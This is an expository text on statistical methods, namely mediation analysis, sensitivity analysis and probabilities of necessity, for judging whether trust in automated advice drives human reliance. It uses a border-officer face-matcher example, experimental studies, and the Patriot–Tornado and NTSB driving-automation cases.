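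Yazan and colleagues had the largest sample. Participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional flood barrier, talked to a chatbot that argued against the experts, then decided again. Trust in the chatbot's competence predicted rejecting the budget, controlling for the first decision (β = 0.209, p = 0.040). But neither warmth nor personal context detectably changed trust, so there was little change in trust that could affect the decision. The 95% intervals for the two indirect effects both included zero (−0.057 to 0.033 and −0.070 to 0.019).

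This null result is little evidence on whether trust affects reliance. The coefficient of 0.209 doesn't settle the question either, because participants rated their trust after the second decision. Also, a readiness to defer to machines produced a coefficient of 0.2 in the model where trust had no effect on reliance, though the two numbers are on different scales and their closeness is a coincidence. Yazan and colleagues say that these associations do not establish trust as a mechanism.

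### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement is about what to call trust. Wiczorek and Manzey varied the reliability of an alarm and found that its perceived reliability predicted how often people responded, but they could not establish that trust mediated the effect. If trust is the probability a person gives to the advice being right, perceived reliability is very close to trust, and the finding supports the usual explanation that trust carries the effect of reliability to reliance. The finding counts against that explanation only if trust is some further attitude. Adjusting for perceived reliability while testing such an attitude may remove most of what other researchers mean by trust.

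The behaviours used to measure reliance also differ. An officer who trusts the matcher may accept its result more often without pressing the button any faster, because her speed depends on practice and what else she is doing. It is therefore consistent to find that trust mediates the effect of reliability on agreement but not on reaction time.

Small samples would produce conflicting results even if every study measured the same thing. Suppose the correlation between reliability and trust is 0.3, and the correlation between trust and reliance, after adjusting for reliability, is also 0.3. A study with one set of scores from each of 44 people would find each link statistically significant about half the time, and both only about a quarter of the time. Testing each person under several conditions improves these odds, but a finding of "no mediation" in an experiment of this size is still weak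 evidence that trust has no role.

Confounding can also hide an effect. In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about AI trusted the chatbot's competence less but followed it more. Leaving this self-rated knowledge out of the analysis would make trust look slightly less important than it was. Trust would look more important than it was if the analysis omitted people's readiness to defer. Samples of students, online workers and professional operators may well differ in both traits.

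Finally, stakes differ between experiments. Under the threshold rule, a low-stakes experiment may show no mediation through trust, while a higher-stakes experiment with the same system may show a large amount.

### How strong would a common cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis uses the original data to test how far the conclusion depends on sequential ignorability. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto do this with ρ, the correlation between the influences on trust and the influences on reliance that the two regressions leave out. Sequential ignorability implies ρ = 0. The analyst cannot estimate ρ from the data, so they recalculate the indirect effect for many possible values.

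In the model where trust has no effect, suppose the noise in R has a variance of 0.84, which gives reliance a variance of 1 among officers with the same matcher. The results are

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.05 |

The analyst can calculate the value of 0.28, which is the correlation between trust and reliance among officers with the same matcher. She would have to admit that her indirect effect disappears if ρ is that high. ρ would reach 0.28 if, for example, one common cause accounted for 28% of the variation that the regressions left unexplained in each of trust and reliance. Here U accounts for 50% of that variation in trust and 16% in reliance, which gives the same ρ.

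Some findings hold up much better under this analysis. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto reanalysed an experiment in which 136 students watched a news story that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The public-order version seemed to lower tolerance of the Klan by making viewers more concerned about order, and the sign of this indirect effect would change only if ρ were below −0.68. Political ideology, the most obvious common cause, would probably make ρ positive and so make the true effect stronger than the estimate.

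In research on trust, however, the most obvious common cause is readiness to defer, which raises both trust and reliance, so the likely error is to exaggerate the role of trust. Researchers could measure this readiness before anyone sees the system and adjust for it. The analysis requires only some calculation, but it covers only common causes that come before the treatment, so it would not help with the self-confidence that officers gain from catching a poor matcher's errors.

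### Changing trust as well as reliability

An alternative is to show in one experiment that reliability raises trust and in another that trust raises reliance, but Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto warn that this "causal chain" can fail even if both experiments are perfect. Suppose half the officers follow the manual whatever they think of the matcher. The upgrade raises the share of them with high trust by 0.40, but high trust has no effect on their acceptance. The other half act on their trust but made up their minds about the matcher years ago, so the upgrade has no effect on their trust, while high trust raises their acceptance by 0.40. Averaged over all officers, each effect is 0.20, and the product is 0.04. The true indirect effect is zero, because no officer's trust both responds to the upgrade and affects acceptance.

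The parallel design runs two experiments on random halves of one sample. One randomises only reliability, and the other randomises both reliability and trust. This can sometimes show the sign of the indirect effect, which a single experiment never can. Estimating a single value for that effect requires assuming that reliability and trust do not interact for *any individual*, and researchers can test this only on average. The design also requires that trust set by the experimenter affects decisions exactly as naturally formed trust does. Such an assumption is more credible for some mediators, such as brain activity in a study of unfair offers. Researchers changed that activity with magnetic pulses, and every participant wore the same apparatus without knowing whether it was active. No one has a comparable device for trust, and two ways of raising trust can produce the same trust score but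 have different effects.

In the crossover design, each person goes through both conditions. For example, an officer would use the upgraded matcher and then the old one, while the experimenter held her trust at its earlier level. This would supply the missing quantity for each officer, but an officer who has just used the better matcher will judge the old one against it. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) suggests interviewing people again weeks later to make such carry-over less likely, and notes that this often raises the cost. Holding trust constant is a harder problem than limiting carry-over.

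Another approach splits the treatment instead of setting the mediator. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that in placebo trials, patients in both groups know only that they may be getting the drug, so their expectations should be the same, and any difference in health reflects the drug's direct effect. The border service could likewise install the upgraded matcher at randomly chosen posts without telling anyone which posts have it. If trust depended only on what officers had been told, the difference in acceptance would be the direct effect of reliability and could be measured without a questionnaire. But side effects can reveal to patients that they have the real drug, and a run of accurate results can reveal the upgrade to officers. The method would suit only a short trial, or a post where officers rarely learn of errors.

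Encouragement designs are more realistic because they only nudge the mediator. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) recommends them when researchers cannot manipulate the mediator directly, though it calls the design of experiments for mediation an open challenge. The service could randomise both the upgrade and the note about the matcher's reputation at other airports. The effect of trust on reliance, estimated from the note, is 0.20. Multiplying this by the upgrade's effect on trust gives an indirect effect of 0.04. This calculation needs the assumptions behind the first estimate. It also assumes that trust affects reliance in the same way for officers who trust the matcher more because of the note and for those who trust it more because of the upgrade.

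Even then, a precise estimate requires many officers. With 500 in each group, the earlier range for the effect of trust, −0.10 to 0.50, puts the indirect effect between −0.02 and 0.10, so trust could carry none of the upgrade's effect or all of it. Narrowing the indirect effect to between 0.02 and 0.06 would take about 4,500 officers in each group.

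## Would the decision have been different with less trust?

Suppose a border officer accepts a match without checking it, and the traveller turns out to be using someone else's passport. Her managers say she let him in because she trusted the matcher too much. This is a claim about one officer and one traveller, and it implies that she would not have accepted the match if she had trusted the matcher less. Nobody can rerun her decision, but data on other officers can bound the probability that the claim is true.

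### Changing one thing about a past decision

The method outlined earlier answers such questions in three steps, which Pearl calls abduction (inferring the background terms from what happened), action (changing the supposed cause) and prediction (working out what would have followed).

Suppose the officer is an expert, and U_R is a number between 0 and 1 that sums up her tiredness, the queue and the traveller's appearance. Every value is equally likely. She accepts a match if U_R is below 0.5 when her trust is high, or below 0.3 when it is low. These thresholds reproduce the acceptance rates in the officer table.

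1. The officer had high trust and accepted the match, so U_R was somewhere between 0 and 0.5.
2. We set her trust to low, which means she accepts only if U_R is below 0.3.
3. She would therefore have decided differently if U_R was between 0.3 and 0.5. The probability of this is 0.2/0.5 = 0.40.

In *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, first appeared in 2000), Tian and Pearl call this the probability of necessity (PN), which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both did occur.

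The answer of 0.40 depends on how the model uses U_R. Suppose instead that U_R consists of two unrelated numbers, the first determining whether she accepts with high trust and the second whether she accepts with low trust. Her acceptance then implies that the first number was below 0.5 but gives no information about the second, so the probability that she would not have accepted with low trust is 0.70.

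Both models predict that experts accept 50% of matches with high trust and 30% with low trust, so no experiment on trust could tell them apart. But an inquiry using the first model would find that the officer would probably have accepted the match even with low trust, while one using the second would find that she probably would not have.

### A range from surveys and experiments

An inquiry that does not want to choose a model can still calculate a range. Suppose it has a survey that did not record experience. Out of every 100 decisions, the survey shows:

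| | Officers with high trust | Officers with low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without checking | 41 | 19 |
| Not accepted | 9 | 31 |

Suppose it also has a perfect experiment that gave every officer low trust, and the officers accepted 50 of 100 matches. Of the 50 they did not accept, 31 must come from officers who would have had low trust anyway, because the experiment changed nothing for them. The other 19 come from officers who would normally have had high trust.

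The inquiry needs to know how many of those 19 are among the 41 matches that trusting officers actually accepted. All 19 could be, which gives 19/41 = 0.46. But trusting officers did not accept 9 matches even with high trust, and these may account for 9 of the 19. That leaves 10, and 10/41 = 0.24. In Tian and Pearl's formula, the same sums are

(0.60 − 0.50)/0.41 ≤ PN ≤ (0.50 − 0.31)/0.41

Here 0.60 is the overall acceptance rate in the survey, and the two 0.50s are the shares accepted and not accepted in the experiment. Tian and Pearl prove that narrowing this range requires further data or assumptions. With only the survey or only the experiment, the range would be 0 to 1.

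Recording experience is one way to narrow it. The table below covers only the 50 decisions by officers with high trust.

| | Novices | Experts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 36 | 5 | 41 |
| Not accepted | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Not accepted if trust were low | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Acceptances that low trust would have prevented, at least | 12 − 4 = 8 | 7 − 5 = 2 | 10 |
| Acceptances that low trust would have prevented, at most | 12 | 5 | 17 |
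| Probability of necessity | 0.22 to 0.33 | 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.24 to 0.41 |

The upper limit falls from 0.46 to 0.41 because trusting experts accepted only 5 matches, so low trust could have prevented at most those 5. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds from such background variables in general, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does so from partial knowledge of the causal graph.

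Recording experience helps only a little for the force as a whole. But the managers know whether this officer is a novice or an expert, so they can use the column that applies to her. If she is a novice, she would probably have accepted the match even with low trust. If she is an expert, the data are consistent with any probability from 40% to 100% that low trust would have changed her decision.

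An assumption can reduce each range to a single number. If more trust never makes an officer less likely to accept a given match, all 9 matches that trusting officers did not accept would also have gone unaccepted with low trust. The probability of necessity is then at its lower limit, 10/41 = 0.24. If chance factors are independent across the two situations, as in the model with two unrelated numbers, low trust would have prevented 30% of the novices' acceptances and 70% of the experts':

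(0.3 × 36 + 0.7 × 5)/41 = 14.3/41 = 0.35

The first assumption seems closer to the truth, since independence is doubtful for the reason given earlier. The first assumption also follows from the threshold rule, under which raising trust can only move an officer from checking to accepting. There could be exceptions. For example, an officer who trusts the matcher may take its warning about a blurred photograph seriously and check, while a colleague who ignores the screen lets the traveller through.

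Tian and Pearl give a partial test of this assumption. If it holds, the actual acceptance rate must lie between the rate with everyone's trust set to low and the rate with everyone's trust set to high. The officers' acceptance rate of 0.60 passes, since it is between 0.50 and 0.70. It would also pass if chance factors were independent, so passing does not show that the assumption holds.

Facts about the case can help more. In the earlier threshold-rule example, low trust changes a decision only if the officer puts the harm from accepting bad advice between 5 and 20 units. If the managers could establish that she saw this traveller as a harmless tourist and put the harm below 5, they would know that she would have accepted him even with low trust.

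### Doubling the risk

Courts have often held someone responsible for a harm if an exposure more than doubled the rate of that harm. When there is no confounding, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the rate with the exposure divided by the rate without it. A ratio above 2 therefore means the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the harm. Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative because a ratio below 2 does not show that the exposure was probably unnecessary. For expert officers the ratio is 0.5/0.3 = 1.67, yet the probability of necessity could be as high as 1.

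With confounding, the rule can wrongly attribute a decision to trust. In the survey without experience, the ratio is 0.82/0.38 = 2.16, which gives a probability of 1 − 1/2.16 = 0.54. An inquiry would conclude that the officer's trust was probably decisive, although the survey and the experiment together show that the probability cannot exceed 0.46.

Something with a small average effect can also be decisive in a particular case. Tian and Pearl describe an invented lawsuit over the death of Mr A, who chose to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 patients per thousand died with the drug and 14 without it, so the probability of necessity would seem to be only 1 − 14/16 = 0.125. Outside the trial, 2 of every thousand people who chose the drug died, compared with 28 of every thousand who did not choose it.

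Among 1,000 people who chose the drug and 1,000 who did not, the trial implies that 28 would have died if nobody had taken it. Since 28 of those who avoided the drug did die, none of those who chose it would have died without it, so the drug must have killed Mr A.

A small change in the data would remove this certainty. If 15 per thousand had died without the drug in the trial instead of 14, the probability of necessity could be anything from 0 to 1. Tian and Pearl made up the numbers to show what combining data can achieve, and an inquiry into one officer's trust is unlikely to have data that precise.

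### What the officer would have decided alone

Judging whether someone relied on advice appropriately involves another counterfactual. An officer who accepts a wrong match may have thought the faces matched before she looked at the screen. The matcher misled her only if she would have decided correctly without it.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, address this by recording a person's first decision before showing them the advice. They propose two of the measures described earlier: relative AI reliance (switching from a wrong answer to correct advice) and relative self-reliance (keeping a correct answer when the advice is wrong).

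In their experiment, 199 online participants judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. The AI classified half of these reviews correctly. For one group, it also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 30% | 39% |
| Relative self-reliance | 72% | 69% |
| Average trust, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

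The rise in AI reliance was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the change in self-reliance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). Participants who reported more trust switched to correct advice more often and kept their own correct answers less often. Schemmer and colleagues describe these as effects of trust, but they did not randomise trust, and participants rated it only after the last review, so their reliance could have affected their ratings.

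The first decision shows what a person decided without advice, whereas the managers' claim is about what the officer would have decided with the same advice and less trust. Someone with no idea how to spot a fake review might switch to the AI's answer even if she trusted it very little. She might also have changed her mind on a second look without any advice. A comparison group that answered twice without seeing the AI's answer would show how often that happens.

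The main objection to the design is that making a first decision may affect the second. Schemmer and colleagues accept that it "changes the task itself" and suggest that reluctance to abandon a first answer could explain why participants so rarely switched to correct advice. People in many workplaces also don't have time to make each decision twice.

A border service could instead hide the matcher's result for a random selection of travellers. Officers would decide only once about each traveller, but the service would never see the same decision made with and without advice. It could estimate how much the advice changed acceptance on average, but could give only a range for how many individual decisions the advice changed. Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting each person's unaided answer from data on people who worked without an AI. The results would depend on how accurate those predictions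 are.

### Relying too often or in the wrong cases

An officer who accepts many wrong matches may trust the matcher too much, or she may follow it about as often as she should but on the wrong occasions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two problems in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define a person's reliance level as how often she follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her own judgment, and they compare her results with those of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information.

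Suppose the officer and the matcher disagree about 100 travellers, 60 in good light and 40 in bad light. The matcher is right in 90% of the disagreements in good light and 25% of those in bad light. The officer is right in the rest.

| Policy | Times she follows the matcher | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the matcher | 100 | 64 |
| Follow it only in good light | 60 | 84 |
| The best she could do while following it 70 times | 70 | 79 |
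| What she does: follow it 50 times in good light and 20 times in bad | 70 | 66 |

Always following the matcher is better than never following it, so 64 is the baseline. The most she could gain by combining its judgment with her own is 84 − 64 = 20 correct decisions. Guo and colleagues express both kinds of loss as shares of this gain:

Reliance loss = (84 − 79)/20 = 0.25

Discrimination loss = (79 − 66)/20 = 0.65

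The officer over-relies on the matcher, since she follows it 70 times and the ideal is 60. But a course that lowered her trust until she followed it 60 times would add at most 5 correct decisions. Learning to follow it in good light and doubt it in bad light would add 13, even if she still followed it 70 times.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations had not improved the answers, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance far more.

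The size of that second loss is uncertain. Guo and colleagues calculated the ideal decisions from the same data they used to score them, which makes the ideal decision-maker look too good and the participants' discrimination too poor. They report that their conclusions held with a more cautious method.

Another of their reanalyses is relevant to the objection to first decisions. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, and randomly assigned some to make a prediction before seeing the AI's. The reanalysis found that these people had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss. If making a first prediction caused these differences, experiments that record one would make people seem less prone to over-reliance than they are at work.

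Some experiments use "appropriate reliance" in a much simpler sense. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI gave everyone an overall verdict. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, and some saw explanations. Appropriate reliance was 61.8% with the overall verdict alone and 66.9% with the separate verdicts and explanations added.

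Mishra and colleagues did not record a first decision, and counted reliance as appropriate whenever the final decision was correct. Like the agreement fraction, this measure doesn't show whether someone would have decided the same way alone. The AI judged 75% of the cars correctly, so a participant who accepted every verdict without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, higher than the average of any of the four groups.

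Their more detailed results show where the gain came from.

| | Overall verdict alone | With separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |

Participants followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and their scores rose because it was usually right. The evidence is weaker for the cases where it was wrong, because these made up only 4 of each participant's 16 cars. Separate verdicts had most of their effect when they agreed with each other. Participants seem to have taken agreement as a sign of accuracy, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that it wasn't.

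### Before a report blames overtrust

The officer's managers need evidence that she trusted the matcher too much, and inferring this from her acceptance of a wrong match would be circular. Evidence from before the error would be better, such as her answers to a questionnaire or what she had told colleagues about the matcher. The managers should also look for other reasons she might have accepted the match, such as the manual desk being closed.

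Even proven overtrust may not have affected the decision. Suppose the officer thought the matcher was right about 99% of travellers like this one, when the true figure was 95%. If a check counts as a loss of 1 and admitting an impostor as a loss of 10, as before, she should accept a match when the probability that it is right exceeds 0.9. She would therefore still have accepted this one with calibrated trust of 0.95. The counterfactual should compare her actual trust with the trust she should have had, which may be much higher than the "low trust" of an experiment.

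A different decision must also have prevented the harm. Someone who borrows a passport will probably choose one whose photograph looks like him, so a check might catch only half of such impostors. If the probability that the officer would have checked is 0.24 to 0.41, the probability that she would have caught him is then 0.12 to 0.21. This assumes that officers accept impostors' matches as often as other people's, which the service would have to establish separately.

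In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado aircraft returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the aircraft had been mistaken for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. A copy of the summary in the forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)* describes Patriot crews as trained to react quickly, engage early and "to trust the Patriot system". The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

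The board of inquiry's counterfactual is about delay. Blaming trust also requires assuming that a less trusting crew would have waited, which might not be true. Suppose the crew thought that shooting down a friendly aircraft and being hit by a missile were equally bad, and that waiting meant being hit if the missile was real. They would then fire whenever they thought the system was more likely right than wrong, so lowering their trust from 0.9 to 0.6 would not have changed their decision. Their training encouraged both speed and trust, so a crew with different training might have waited because they trusted the system less or because they felt less need to act quickly.

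The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame for the loss of the Tornado, and listed the failure of the equipment that should have identified it as friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that this equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working. The board also criticised the criteria the Patriot used to classify missiles and the rules for engaging them.

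Several such causes can each be necessary, so their probabilities of necessity need not add up to 1. Perhaps working identification equipment would have saved the aircraft, and so would a more sceptical crew. But if an officer's trust and an impatient supervisor would each have been enough to make her accept a match, removing either one alone would change nothing, and the probability of necessity is zero for both. It would still be odd to say that neither had anything to do with the decision. In such a case, an inquiry should also ask what would have happened if both had been absent.

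*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explicitly mentions overreliance in its findings on two crashes. In each, a Ford hit stationary vehicles while software controlled its steering and speed and the driver was supposed to be watching the road. The software was driving rather than advising, but blaming overtrust requires the same kind of evidence as it does in decision support.

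For the San Antonio crash, Collision Repair Mag quotes the finding that the driver failed to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation system, "stemming from overreliance" on the automation. For the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB named impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. It again traced the distraction to overreliance and misuse. That driver was also travelling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.

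Overreliance is a behavior, and excessive trust is only one possible cause of it. People look at phones and navigation screens in ordinary cars too, so an investigator would need evidence that the driver looked away for longer because he expected the car to brake. A recording of his eyes would show how long he looked away but not what he expected. In Philadelphia, a less trusting driver might have watched the road and still reacted too late because of the alcohol or the speed.

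The NTSB recommended better monitoring of drivers' attention, changes to reduce speeding, and requirements to record crash data. The first two could prevent similar crashes even if trust didn't contribute to the ones investigated. Monitoring, for example, can detect distraction whatever its cause. A campaign to make drivers trust the automation less would help only if their trust was making them look away.
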